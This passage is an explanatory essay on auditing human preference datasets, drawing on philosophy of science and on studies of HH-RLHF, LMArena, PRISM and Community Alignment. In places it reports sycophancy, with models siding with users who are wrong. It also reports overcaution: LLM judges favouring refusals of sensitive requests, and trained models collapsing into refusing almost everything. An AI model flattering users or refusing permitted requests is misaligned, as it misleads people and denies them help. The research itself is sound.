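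Salmon's *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes* recounts an example of this from 19th-century optics, when physicists were choosing between wave and particle theories of light. David Brewster had found that certain gases remove precise colors from sunlight, leaving dark lines in its spectrum. Neither theory could explain the lines. The explanation involved the structure of atoms and required physics that nobody had yet conceived.

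Physicists could tell from the dark lines that something was missing. An auditor can similarly suspect a missing attribute when the listed ones fail to predict many of the choices, but not if the missing attribute is constant across the dataset.

*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* restates Stanford's argument in terms of probability. If there is probably an unconceived theory at least as plausible as the best available one, then "something not on the list" should get about as much probability as the best theory. Ruling out the other listed theories then can't raise the best one's probability much above 1/2.

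The same limit applies to an auditor who wants to explain why judges favor longer responses. Suppose she assigns a probability of 0.4 to a taste for length, 0.2 to the extra accuracy of longer responses, and 0.4 to a cause she has not listed. She then rules out accuracy by having judges compare equally accurate responses. The probabilities of length and of an unlisted cause each rise to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.4), or 0.5. If the real cause is that judges prefer discreet responses, which take more words, the test does not help her identify it.

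The article also criticizes Stanford, arguing that his historical cases show at most that people are bad at noticing alternatives that exist, not that any exist now. Likewise, a record of overlooked attributes would mean that an auditor's failure to find more is weak evidence that the current list is complete, but it would not prove that the list has a gap.

### The catch-all hypothesis

The philosopher Abner Shimony used the term "catch-all" for the hypothesis that every listed explanation is false. Adding it makes any list of explanations logically complete. But a Bayesian, who updates probabilities using evidence, must then give it a prior (its probability before the evidence comes in) and a likelihood (how probable the evidence would be if the catch-all were true).

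Statisticians argued about the prior and the likelihood of "something else" in a 1962 discussion that *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reproduces. Leonard Savage thought that the prior was usually very small. George Barnard replied that "something else" has no usable likelihood, because we don't know how probable it is that a penny lands heads if "something else" is true. According to Salmon, Shimony later recommended a fairly high prior, because experience shows that science is difficult and that the right hypothesis has often not yet occurred to anyone. Salmon agreed with Barnard that the likelihood is intractable, since estimating it would mean guessing the future history of science.

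For an auditor, the catch-all is the hypothesis that the list omits at least one relevant attribute. If the missing attribute differs within pairs, Salmon's difficulty applies, because nobody can say what choices to expect from an unspecified preference. If it never differs within a pair, the likelihoods are easy to compare, because the judges' choices are equally probable whether or not people care about it. An auditor who starts out 30% confident that the list omits a relevant attribute of this second kind should still be 30% confident after reading a million choices.

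Salmon avoids the problem by comparing two listed theories with each other, which removes the catch-all from the calculation. An auditor can compare two listed attributes in the same way, and may find that length explains the choices much better than accuracy does. But this comparison can't show that the list is complete, because completeness is a claim about the attributes that aren't on it.

### When a failed search counts as evidence

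In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) give the most optimistic answer to Stanford and Shimony. They consider a theory that scientists cannot yet test, and for which no one has found an alternative despite years of trying. This failure is more likely if few alternatives exist, and a theory with few alternatives is more likely to be right. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, the failure raises the probability of the theory. Only someone who is certain that there are infinitely many alternatives can deny this. Their example is the Higgs mechanism, which physicists trusted for decades partly because they had found no alternative. Physicists detected the Higgs particle at the Large Hadron Collider in 2012.

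Van Basshuysen (2015) objects that the proof assumes what it should establish, because an empiricist need not accept that a theory becomes more probable when it has fewer rivals. This objection is serious in physics but does not affect an auditor, whose hypothesis is that the list of attributes is complete. A complete list is by definition one with no relevant attributes missing, so the number of missing attributes determines whether the hypothesis is true.

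A more important assumption for an audit is that the search is more likely to come up empty when there is less to find. A search confined to a fixed vocabulary does not meet this condition for attributes outside that vocabulary. Running the same 87-attribute audit on ten more datasets would find no new attribute whether or not one was missing, so the result would not be evidence of completeness. Interviewing patients meets the condition because a patient can mention something the auditor had not considered.

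Even then, the strength of the evidence depends on how good the interviews are. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that her list is complete. If something is missing, good interviews would reveal it 90% of the time and poor ones 10% of the time, and she thinks hers are equally likely to be good or poor. If the interviews turn up nothing, the chance that the list is complete rises from 20% to 33%, while the chance that the interviews were poor rises from 50% to 77%. A second round that also turns up nothing raises the chance of completeness only to 38%, because poor interviews would probably turn up nothing again even if the list were incomplete. If she had known from the start that the interviews were good, the first round would have raised it to 71% and the second to 96%.

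Dawid and colleagues recognize that failure to find an alternative also supports the hypothesis that the problem is too hard for the people working on it, and may support it more strongly than the hypothesis that few alternatives exist. Their proof assumes that the difficulty of the search is independent of the number of alternatives. This is doubtful for an audit, since people's subtler concerns may be both numerous and hard to elicit. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general version without this assumption.

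*The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) concludes that the no-alternatives argument cannot provide significant support on its own and needs other arguments, such as one from the past success of similar theories. For an auditor, the equivalent would be earlier audits by the same method whose lists still looked complete after years of use. The philosopher Tushar Menon has argued that the no-alternatives argument is significant only if one starts with contrived probabilities. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the required probabilities are plausible in a successful research field. Auditors of preference datasets do not yet have a long record of success.

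### Whether the argument proves too much

One could make a similar argument about almost any empirical claim. A drug might be safe for all 10,000 patients in a trial and still harm people with a rare condition that none of them had. If this possibility were a reason to reject every audit, it would also be a reason to reject every drug trial. *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections* (2016) applies Stanford's reasoning to his own position. Philosophers too have a history of failing to think of objections, so by a parallel argument nobody should believe Stanford's conclusion.

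Shimony did not think that a high prior for the catch-all should lead to general doubt. In *Vindication*, he warns that if unspecified biases are enough to undermine belief in every test, skepticism will "block the road to inquiry". When one investigator suspects a particular bias and another does not, they can run a further check, and their judgments will often converge. An auditor with a specific worry about affordability can likewise check whether the cost of care ever differs within pairs.

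The argument against certification is compatible with all of this. Its third premise sets a standard that applies only to certificates, and few empirical claims meet it. An auditor who can't certify that a dataset covers every relevant attribute may still have good reason to be 90% confident that it does, just as a doctor may have good reason to prescribe a drug after a successful trial.

An audit still differs from ordinary sampling. If an inspector tests 10,000 randomly chosen can openers from a factory and finds no defects, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 are defective. Her confidence grows with every can opener she tests, because a defective one would fail the test. The auditor whose vocabulary contains only accuracy and length could examine 10,000 more pairs without learning anything about affordability. She would learn more by asking 50 patients in the second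 country what they want from medical advice, since some of them would very likely mention cost.

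## What audits of real preference datasets found and left unexplained

Researchers who audit real preference datasets have found preferences that no developer would have wanted to teach. The candidate explanations they considered range from a single attribute chosen in advance to thousands of reasons proposed by a language model. The more open searches found attributes that narrower ones missed, but left much of the judges' behavior unexplained. None could have found a preference about an attribute that did not vary in the data.

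### Audits with a fixed list

The narrowest audits start from one suspected attribute. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues studied models' tendency to side with users whether or not the users are right. They found it in five AI assistants and reported that people prefer responses that agree with them. Since then, a common explanation for sycophancy has been that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

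*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on three datasets: HH-RLHF, Community Alignment, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website (since renamed LMArena) where visitors compare the answers of two models. A language model rated each response on a seven-step scale of agreeableness. The preferred response was more often the more agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment.

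But the two responses were equally agreeable in 40% of the pairs from HH-RLHF, 52% of those from Chatbot Arena and 70% of those from Community Alignment. These pairs can't show whether judges prefer agreement. In the remaining pairs, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The judges in the first two datasets therefore favored agreement about equally, and the margin is smaller in Chatbot Arena only because fewer of its pairs differ in agreeableness.

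Agreement is also the right response when the user is right, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues split the pairs by whether the user's claim was valid. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena favored agreement by 23.4 points and HH-RLHF by 3.4, while Community Alignment favored it by -2.3. An auditor who measured only agreement would have reported a modest preference for it in Chatbot Arena and missed how strongly visitors there favored agreeing with people who were wrong.

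*DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) uses a longer list, with 11 "relevant" attributes, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, taken from an existing reward model, and 21 "irrelevant" ones, such as tone and humor, that Huang and Goyal chose themselves. For 200 random pairs from each of several datasets, GPT-4o-mini picked the three most prominent differences between the responses and, where it made sense, judged which response was better on each one. Only 36 to 43% of these differences were both relevant and in favor of the preferred response.

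The list ends with "other", which covers every unnamed attribute and which Huang and Goyal classify as irrelevant. If GPT-4o-mini detected that one response was more discreet and labeled the difference "other", that difference would count as noise, however much patients cared about it. If discretion was only the fourth most prominent difference, it would not be counted at all.

Their pilot study shows that such a list can omit a relevant attribute. They trained a model on pairs in which the preferred response always came from one language model and the rejected response from a weaker one. After training, the model won 9.0% of its comparisons against GPT-4, down from 10.4%. Huang and Goyal read its answers and counted tokens, the small units of text that models process. They found that it used many more emojis than before, and that emojis were also more common in the preferred responses. Emojis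 are not among the 32 attributes, and the closest is probably "writing style".

### Asking a language model for the reasons

An auditor can ask a language model to guess why each response won, instead of writing a list of attributes. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, did this for 18,319 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o proposed 4,469 distinct reasons and then grouped them into 230 categories. Vodrahalli and colleagues kept the 21 categories that occurred in at least 1% of the comparisons, and these cover more than 89% of the reasons. The most common were clarity, thoroughness and accuracy.

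That percentage measures how well the short list summarizes the long one, because GPT-4o generated every reason in the total. Any reasons that GPT-4o missed do not lower the figure. The 1% threshold also removed 209 categories, each with fewer than about 183 comparisons, and a preference about privacy could easily have been one of them.

Vodrahalli and colleagues also tested the 21 categories on people. Fifty raters looked at 20 comparisons each and chose among six possible reasons for the recorded choice, one of which was "other reason(s)". The raters selected that option 8.35% of the time, and Vodrahalli and colleagues concluded that the categories cover over 90% of all real human preferences. This seems too strong. The raters were explaining strangers' choices, and once they found a plausible reason on the list, they had little need to look for another. They were also asked why one response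 won, so an attribute that both responses shared could not be the answer.

Inverse Constitutional AI, which Arduin Findeis and colleagues published in 2025, condenses a dataset into a short list of principles. A language model reads individual pairs and proposes principles that might explain the choices. The procedure then clusters similar proposals and ranks them using further annotation.

Movva and colleagues compared Inverse Constitutional AI with their own method on five datasets, using the top ten features from each method per dataset. After controlling for length, 28 of the 50 principles from Inverse Constitutional AI were statistically significant predictors of the choices, compared with 43 of the 50 features from their own method. On LMArena, none of the principles captured the voters' preference for headings and bold text or for unsafe responses.

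When both sets of features went into the same regression, however, 21 of the principles were still significant. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, Inverse Constitutional AI did better, with eight significant features to the four from Movva and colleagues' method. Each method found something that the other's top ten lacked. Movva and colleagues' method produces 32 features per dataset, so some of what its top ten lacked may be further down the list.

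### From differences to named preferences

Movva and colleagues analyze the responses first and use the judges' choices only at the end. An embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, converts each response into 1,536 numbers. They subtract response B's numbers from response A's and train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A feature's value is positive when response A has more of it and negative when response B does.

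In the second step, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes the difference in words. It does this five times with different examples. A smaller model then applies each description to 300 other pairs, and the best description is kept only if the smaller model's answers correlate significantly with the feature's values. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features in a dataset get a description that passes. The other 12 or so also capture some recurring difference between responses, but the auditor cannot report what it is.

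The third step is a regression for each described feature, with the difference in word count as a control:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in word count)

Here α is a constant, and β and γ are weights estimated from the choices. Without the control for length, a feature could look popular only because responses with it tend to be longer. Movva and colleagues use β to calculate how much the feature changes a response's chance of winning at a given length. They caution that these are correlations, so a feature may not have caused the judges' choices.

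On LMArena, refusing the user's request lowers a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in that dataset. In many of these pairs, one response correctly refused a toxic request, and voters overwhelmingly chose the other, which complied. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowers the win rate by 14 points, and so does deflecting a question or expressing uncertainty instead of answering directly.

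The HH-RLHF results may explain why *Preference learning in shades of gray*, which examined the same dataset, found nearly identical refusal rates for chosen and rejected responses. If judges like refusals of harmful requests but dislike evasive answers to ordinary ones, the two preferences can largely cancel when averaged over the whole dataset.

Even a well-described feature can mislead. In Community Alignment, emphasizing environmental sustainability lowers the win rate by 34 points. Hostility to environmental concerns probably doesn't explain the drop, since 75% of the judges identify as center or left-leaning. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that the responses had brought up sustainability where it was irrelevant to the question. A reward model could still learn to penalize the topic everywhere, including in answers to people who ask about it.

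### Fixing a preference the audit found

Movva and colleagues also tested whether this kind of knowledge is useful in training. A reward model they trained on the LMArena data chose correctly on 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model had learned to favor unsafe answers. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons in which the refusal feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. It scored 46.2% on the safety questions, with no measurable loss on the rest of the benchmark.

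This is good evidence that an audit with an open vocabulary can be useful in practice. The method found a dislike of refusals that nobody had specified in advance, and correcting a small number of labels removed much of the damage. But the correction was possible only because the dataset contained pairs in which one response refused and the other complied.

### Checking the features against people's explanations

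Some judges in Community Alignment wrote down why they preferred a response. Movva and colleagues did not use these explanations to find their features, so the explanations could serve as a check on those features. In a sample of 5,000 explanations, GPT-5 classified 60.4% as matching at least one of the four features most active for that pair of responses, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random.

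The difference shows that the features reflect reasons people give. But about 40% of explanations have no match, and the result for random features suggests that some of the matches are accidental. A missing match doesn't always mean that the method overlooked an attribute, because explanations are often short or vague, and people are not very good at describing their own reasoning.

Three outside researchers also rated 47 of the leading features, and found all of them interpretable and 41 helpful for understanding what people prefer. Such ratings help readers decide whether to trust an entry in an audit report, but they can't reveal a missing entry. Movva and colleagues also obtained similar features from HH-RLHF with a different embedding model and with a different random starting point, but repeating the method can't reveal a missing entry either.

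### The third that the features do not predict

Another way to look for missing attributes is to measure how well the known ones predict the choices. Movva and colleagues compare their 32 features with a regression on all 1,536 embedding differences and a reward model fine-tuned from a small Llama model. They score each predictor by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The last column of the table shows the features' gain over 0.5 divided by the reward model's gain.

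| Dataset | 32 features | Full embedding | Reward model | Share of the reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

On average, the features capture 67% of the reward model's gain over guessing and 84% of the full embedding's gain. About a third of the reward model's gain is therefore unexplained. A simple regression on the full embedding captures 77% of the reward model's gain, so roughly 10 of the missing 33 percentage points are lost when the autoencoder reduces the embedding to 32 features. The regression misses the other 23 even with the full embedding.

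The first, smaller loss could come from attributes that have no feature, or from detail that the features blur. Adding features may not reduce this loss. When Movva and colleagues went from 32 features to 128, prediction did not improve, but the number of distinct features in Community Alignment rose from 24 to 72. The larger set therefore covered many more of the ways in which the responses differ, and an auditor who stopped at 32 features because predictions had stopped improving would have missed them.

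Part of the larger loss probably comes from interactions with the prompt. The features describe only the responses, but whether an attribute is welcome can depend on the prompt. Adding terms for such interactions to the embedding regression for HH-RLHF raised its AUC from 0.647 to 0.674, which closes about a fifth of the gap to the reward model's AUC.

Correctness is probably another part of what the audits left unexplained. Movva and colleagues think text embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is correct, so before the analysis they removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those about mathematics and code. An auditor who used this method on the medical dataset might therefore find little about accuracy, although patients probably care about it most.

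Some preferences may also be hard to put into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, studied judgments that people had made for other purposes, such as accepting papers, awarding prizes and voting for jokes. They combined four methods for discovering criteria, including one based on sparse autoencoders, and compared these criteria with a model trained directly on the texts. The criteria accounted for at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61 to 85% in humor, creative writing and peer review.

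The gap tended to be larger when more people took part in the judgment. Spangher and colleagues tested several other explanations for it but do not claim to have shown that the remainder is tacit knowledge, which people share but cannot state. If some of it is, an auditor could search for a long time and still be unable to name what the judges were responding to.

### Why closing the gap would not be enough

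Even an audit that captured all of the reward model's gain could miss a relevant attribute. In the medical dataset where the two responses never differ on privacy, an audit with only accuracy and length would capture all of the gain, though the choices don't determine the weight on privacy.

The percentages in the table therefore do not measure how completely a dataset covers what people care about. The features explain 93% of the gain on LMArena and 30% on HH-RLHF, which suggests that choices on LMArena follow simpler patterns but does not mean that its pairs differ on more of the attributes that matter. The reward model is not an upper limit either, because a better one might find patterns in the same choices that this one missed.

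Adding judges would not solve the problem if they compare the same responses. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* compares the choices of three language models with those of human annotators on more than 27,000 pairs from human preference datasets. The models favored refusing sensitive requests more than people did. They were also biased against legal advice that encourages active steps such as calling the police or filing a lawsuit. Both findings concern how the judges chose among the responses they saw.

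### Starting from what people say they want

An auditor could also build the vocabulary by asking people what matters to them. PRISM did something like this in late 2023. Before talking to any model, participants rated how important several attributes were to them, such as factuality, safety and creativity. In each conversation, up to four models then answered the participant's opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100.

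Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared these stated priorities with the ratings, using data from 1,396 people and 29,347 responses. They focused on seven of the surveyed attributes and approximated each with a simple text proxy. For safety, for example, they counted phrases that express caution. They also measured five features the survey had not covered: length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases that praise or validate the user, and refusals or disclaimers.

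Length had the strongest association with the ratings. A response one standard deviation longer than others to the same prompt scored 5.56 points higher, after controlling for the other features, the model that wrote it and its position on the screen. The strongest text proxy, relevance to the prompt, was associated with a 3.69-point increase, while phrases of caution made almost no difference. Lists and headings were associated with scores 1.93 points higher, and refusals or disclaimers with scores 2.14 points lower.

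The five unsurveyed features were at least as informative as the seven proxies. Model identity and response position explain 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Adding the proxies raises this to 22.6%, adding the unsurveyed features instead raises it to 23.1%, and adding both raises it to 25.6%. Some of the remaining variation is surely noise in people's ratings, but the study provides no way to measure how much.

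Someone who relied on the survey alone would thus have missed several things that people rewarded. But the search was not very open, because Chen and colleagues chose the five extra features themselves and had included length in their plan after a preliminary check of its association with ratings. They showed that a list of seven attributes omitted some of the features on a list of twelve, but not what the list of twelve omits.

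The comparison also relied on proxies, most of which tracked people's perceptions poorly. Chen and colleagues could check this because, after each conversation, participants had rated the response they liked best on the same seven attributes. The proxy for factuality, which counts numbers and capitalized words, had a standardized association of only 0.01 with perceived factuality, compared with 0.09 for length. Relevance to the prompt was a similarly poor guide to perceived helpfulness. People may have rewarded longer responses partly because they seemed more factual. If so, the survey had covered part of what mattered, but the proxy had failed to measure it.

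An auditor can therefore name the right attribute and still fail to detect the preference for it. Participants who gave an attribute high priority did not, on average, reward its text proxy noticeably more than others did. But they gave higher ratings to models that other participants had perceived as strong on that attribute. An auditor using only the proxies might have concluded that people's stated priorities had little to do with their ratings.

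Free-text comments supplied some of what the survey left out. At least 24% of participants asked for longer or more detailed answers, and at least 7% asked for shorter ones. The true share who made such requests is probably higher, because the rules used to detect them caught only about a fifth of them. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones, but the relative importance participants had assigned to the seven attributes did not predict that weight.

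PRISM's separate ratings could in principle reveal something about an attribute that all the responses to a prompt share. Chen and colleagues, however, compare each response only with others in the same conversation. This sensibly removes differences between prompts and between people, some of whom give higher scores than others, but it also removes the effect of anything the responses have in common. To keep that effect, an auditor would have to separate it from the difficulty of the question and the generosity of the rater.

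### A search that found nothing

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches for superficial patterns that predict labels. A language model reads examples and proposes patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The procedure tests every pattern for an association with the labels, then retests the successful ones on held-out examples. Because each pattern is code, anyone can run it on a new dataset and get the same result as anyone else who does.

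They applied this search to six subsets of RewardBench 2. In the safety subset, the strongest pattern was an apologetic refusal, which perfectly predicted the label whenever it appeared. A teacherly opening predicted the preferred response in the mathematics subset, as did headings in the factual accuracy subset. Length and formatting dominated the results for another subset.

The method can miss patterns that are known to be present. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran it on CivilComments, a collection of online comments that people have labeled for mentions of eight identity groups, but withheld the labels. The ten features it selected covered six of the groups and missed male and female. This may be partly because the method returns only its ten best features, but nothing in the results would have shown a reader that two groups were missing.

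The language model proposed 95 candidate patterns for Precise_IF, a subset of RewardBench 2, and none had a significant association with the labels. Ravuru and Srivastava could not tell whether the subset has no superficial pattern or has one that their code cannot express. They acknowledge that differences in meaning, topic or style are often impossible to write as a simple test on the text.

The subset concerns whether responses follow precise instructions, which helps explain how such a search could miss a real preference. One prompt might ask for exactly three paragraphs and another for an answer without commas. A judge would prefer the response that follows the instruction in both cases, but counting paragraphs or commas would not identify the better response across the whole subset. The auditor would need to test whether each response does what its own prompt asks, and a list of 95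 surface patterns may not include such a test.

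## Experiments that change which responses people compare

An audit of an existing dataset cannot show how the judges would have chosen between responses they never saw, so researchers have to change the responses to find out. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) kept the prompts and the judge the same and changed only the source of the responses. Their results are the clearest evidence so far that important attributes can be nearly constant in a real dataset.

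### What people chose and what models wrote

The study focuses on two dimensions of values that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey, an international poll. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Traditional values emphasize religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride, while secular-rational values emphasize reason and individual autonomy. The second runs from survival to self-expression values. Survival values put economic and physical security first and are associated with low trust and tolerance, while self-expression values favor environmental protection, gender equality and a say in political and economic decisions. If a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", a traditional answer might offer the comfort of faith, while a secular-rational one might say that healing takes time.

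Zhang and colleagues chose 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or a wedding toast. For each prompt, they had Meta's Llama-3.3-70B write answers that reflected different values. They then selected three of these answers, one from each end of a dimension of values and one that was balanced. The two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions account for 70% of the prompts. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, totaling 15,000 people. Each person saw 20 of the prompts and chose among the three selected answers and Llama's ordinary one.

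A choice scored 1 if the answer expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, 0.5 if it was balanced, and 0 if it expressed traditional or survival values. Within every country, people's average scores varied widely on both dimensions. The researchers also had 21 language models write their own answers to the same prompts, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one. In English, almost all the models' averages fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people's scores were at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions. The models leaned the same way, but less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some wrote more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

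Differences among the answers to a single prompt matter most for preference data. Developers usually generate these answers by running a model several times independently, with a temperature setting that controls how randomly it picks each word. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers this way, the set included a traditional answer 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time, on average across models. They report that 60 to 80% of sets lacked such an answer, but their averages imply 85% for traditional answers and 70% for survival-oriented ones. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, because more random wording does not necessarily express different values.

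Drawing more answers per prompt would help only slowly. If every answer has the same chance of being traditional, and 15% of four-answer sets include a traditional one, that chance is about 4%. A developer would need about 23 answers per prompt for a 60% chance of including a traditional one, but judges usually compare at most four.

### How much the 41% figure can support

The survey probably overstates the gap between people and models because its scores leave out every case in which someone picked Llama's ordinary answer. Americans picked that answer 61% of the time and Indians 35%. Zhang and colleagues excluded these cases because the ordinary answer usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, so people often had two answers of that kind to choose from. With these cases included, the scores shifted toward self-expression, although every country still had many people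 on the survival side.

Chance also contributes to the spread among people. If the two dimensions were equally common, each participant saw about seven prompts on each, and the typical American had about three left once the ordinary answers were excluded. Someone who chose at random in three such cases would score 1/3 or lower 37% of the time. The models' averages cover all the prompts, so they vary much less by chance.

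Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue more generally in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any claim that models are too alike depends on the analyst's baseline, and that a human baseline requires choosing a population and a notion of diversity. But these doubts do not apply to the training experiment, which does not use the survey's answers.

### Training on three sets of candidates

Zhang and colleagues built three preference datasets from 5,463 training prompts and 608 test prompts in PRISM. In the first, the candidate responses were independent samples from Llama-3.3-70B. The second used PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models. In the third, Llama was told to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values".

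They call this last method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. On the survey prompts, the instruction raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60% and the share with a survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%, even though it names none of the four values.

GPT-4o then labeled all three datasets, judging by one value at a time, for example by always choosing the most traditional response. The researchers used these labels to adapt two Llama models to each of the four values. They tried four methods: showing the model ten preferred responses in its prompt, fine-tuning it to imitate the preferred responses, Direct Preference Optimization, and a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The same judge then compared each adapted model's answers with the original model's. A 50% win rate means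 that the adapted model did not shift toward the value.

The table gives the win rates for the smaller Llama model, which has 8 billion parameters, after Direct Preference Optimization.

| Value the judge preferred | One model, independent samples | 21 models | One model, asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
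| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Zhang and colleagues report that win rates rose from near chance to around 70–90% across the fine-tuning methods. The gains for secular-rational values were smaller, with win rates of only 55–70% even on the diverse candidates. Perhaps the original models were already so secular that they could not become much more so.

Since the prompts and the judge were the same throughout, the experiment shows that missing variation in the candidates caused most of the failure to learn. It also shows that using more models is a poor substitute for asking one model to vary its answers. The judge agreed with human labels only about 86% of the time on the traditional dimension and 78% on the survival dimension. But it both labeled the data and graded the results, so the experiment tested whether a model could learn this judge's preferences, whether or not they matched human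 labels.

In the GRPO runs, some models collapsed into refusing or answering "no" to almost everything, so the researchers adjusted the penalty for drifting from the original model. They often used a stronger penalty with the independently sampled candidates, which would by itself lower the win rate. For traditional values, however, the penalty was the same whether the single model's candidates were independent or diverse. Switching from independent to diverse candidates still raised the win rate from 51% to 83% for the smaller Llama model and from 62% to 79% for the larger one.

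Some results for the first two datasets are clearly above chance, such as 68% for self-expression. The coverage figures count only whether an answer falls on one side of a balanced response, but two answers on the same side can differ in degree, and the judge could choose between them. The values therefore varied only slightly in these datasets, and the models learned a little from the differences.

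A judge with one criterion is also unusually easy to learn from. Real people weigh a response's values against its clarity, relevance and length, so a model would learn less about any one of these from the same amount of variation. Even with this judge, variation was not always enough. When the models' prompt contained only ten preferred responses, the win rates for survival values were 43% and 53% with the diverse candidates.

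### How the sampling method changes what a dataset can measure

Zhang and colleagues used negatively correlated sampling to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Llama-3.3-70B generated every response. In the first turn of a conversation, people chose among one ordinary response and three generated to represent diverse values. In later turns, all four responses were generated to represent diverse values.

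Annotators for Community Alignment and PRISM received the same instruction, to start a conversation about something that reflects their values. Movva and colleagues found that responses in PRISM differ mainly in style, tone and refusal. On abortion, one response may give substantive information while the other declines to discuss it. They found that the style in Community Alignment is fairly consistent, and that responses differ in topic and values, such as whether they bring up social justice or recommend luxury or budget options. The sampling method probably explains this contrast, as Movva and colleagues suggest, although the datasets also have different prompts and judges.

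In Community Alignment, 29 of the 31 describable features predicted the judges' choices, compared with 13 of 23 in PRISM. The share is higher partly because Community Alignment is much larger, which makes weak preferences easier to detect.

A developer who switched between PRISM's sampling method and the new one would close some gaps in coverage and open others. In PRISM, giving an informative answer instead of refusing or replying very briefly raises the win rate by 44 percentage points. None of the 31 features in Community Alignment concerns refusals, so an auditor with only that dataset could probably say little about whether people dislike them.

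The prompts restrict variation too. Llama also wrote the 1,146 English prompts that Zhang and colleagues supplied to the judges, and it was instructed to avoid physical health, mental health, politics and several other subjects. Judges could raise these subjects in their own prompts, but unless they did, the dataset would contain no comparison between a discreet and an indiscreet answer about someone's epilepsy, however diverse the answers to other questions were.

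The sampling method may also explain why so many answers in Community Alignment brought up sustainability where it was irrelevant, since asking for diverse values probably encourages this. In one example, a beginner asks for help building a website, and the rejected answer begins with the environmental impact of being online and recommends a host that uses renewable energy.

What judges record also matters. PRISM participants rated every candidate, but *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) observes that in Community Alignment the candidates a judge did not choose cannot be ranked against one another. If a judge chooses an ordinary answer over both a discreet one and an indiscreet one, the choice does not show which of those two the judge would have preferred, even though they differ in how they handle privacy.

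### The diversity a generator thinks of

Zhang and colleagues knew which values to test before they built their datasets. They had taken four possible dimensions from earlier research and explored them with about 200 people in each country, who chose among prepared answers and also wrote their own. The two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions stood out. The search was fairly open, but they acknowledge that it could have missed values that appeared in neither the prepared answers nor the participants' own.

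They describe the failure of ordinary sampling as a "strong negative result" and the success of their own method as a weaker result, because they measured the improvement only on these dimensions. One important attribute that ordinary sampling leaves nearly constant is enough to establish the negative result. To show that the new method covers everything important, they would have had to test attributes that nobody had named.

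Some of their examples suggest that the method also produces responses that differ on values they did not test. When a user writes "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", four independent samples from GPT-4o all begin "Of course!" and ask what is on the user's mind. When asked for diverse values, GPT-4o wrote one answer that treats procrastination as a sign the user needs a break and another that offers to talk through the neglected task. These answers differ in the weight they give productivity, which is not one of the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions.

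But a generator can vary its answers only in the ways it associates with "diverse values". For the man whose sister has epilepsy, it might write one answer that stresses family duty and another that stresses independence, while every answer tells him to inform the whole office. The developer could ask for answers that differ in discretion, but would first have to think of that attribute. Even for the values Zhang and colleagues measured, 40% of the diverse sets contained no traditional answer and 47% contained no survival-oriented answer.

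Later work supports asking for several answers at once but shows the limits of relying on one model. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 18 models write 50 answers each to open-ended prompts from real users. They scored each model by the total quality of its distinct answers, as a percentage of the total that 50 distinct answers of the highest quality would receive. The best single model reached 23.8%, while choosing the best model for each prompt would have reached 33.0%. Requesting all the answers in a single prompt gave the most diverse sets. The quality scores came from a reward model, so an answer whose merits that model had not learned to detect would add little to the total.

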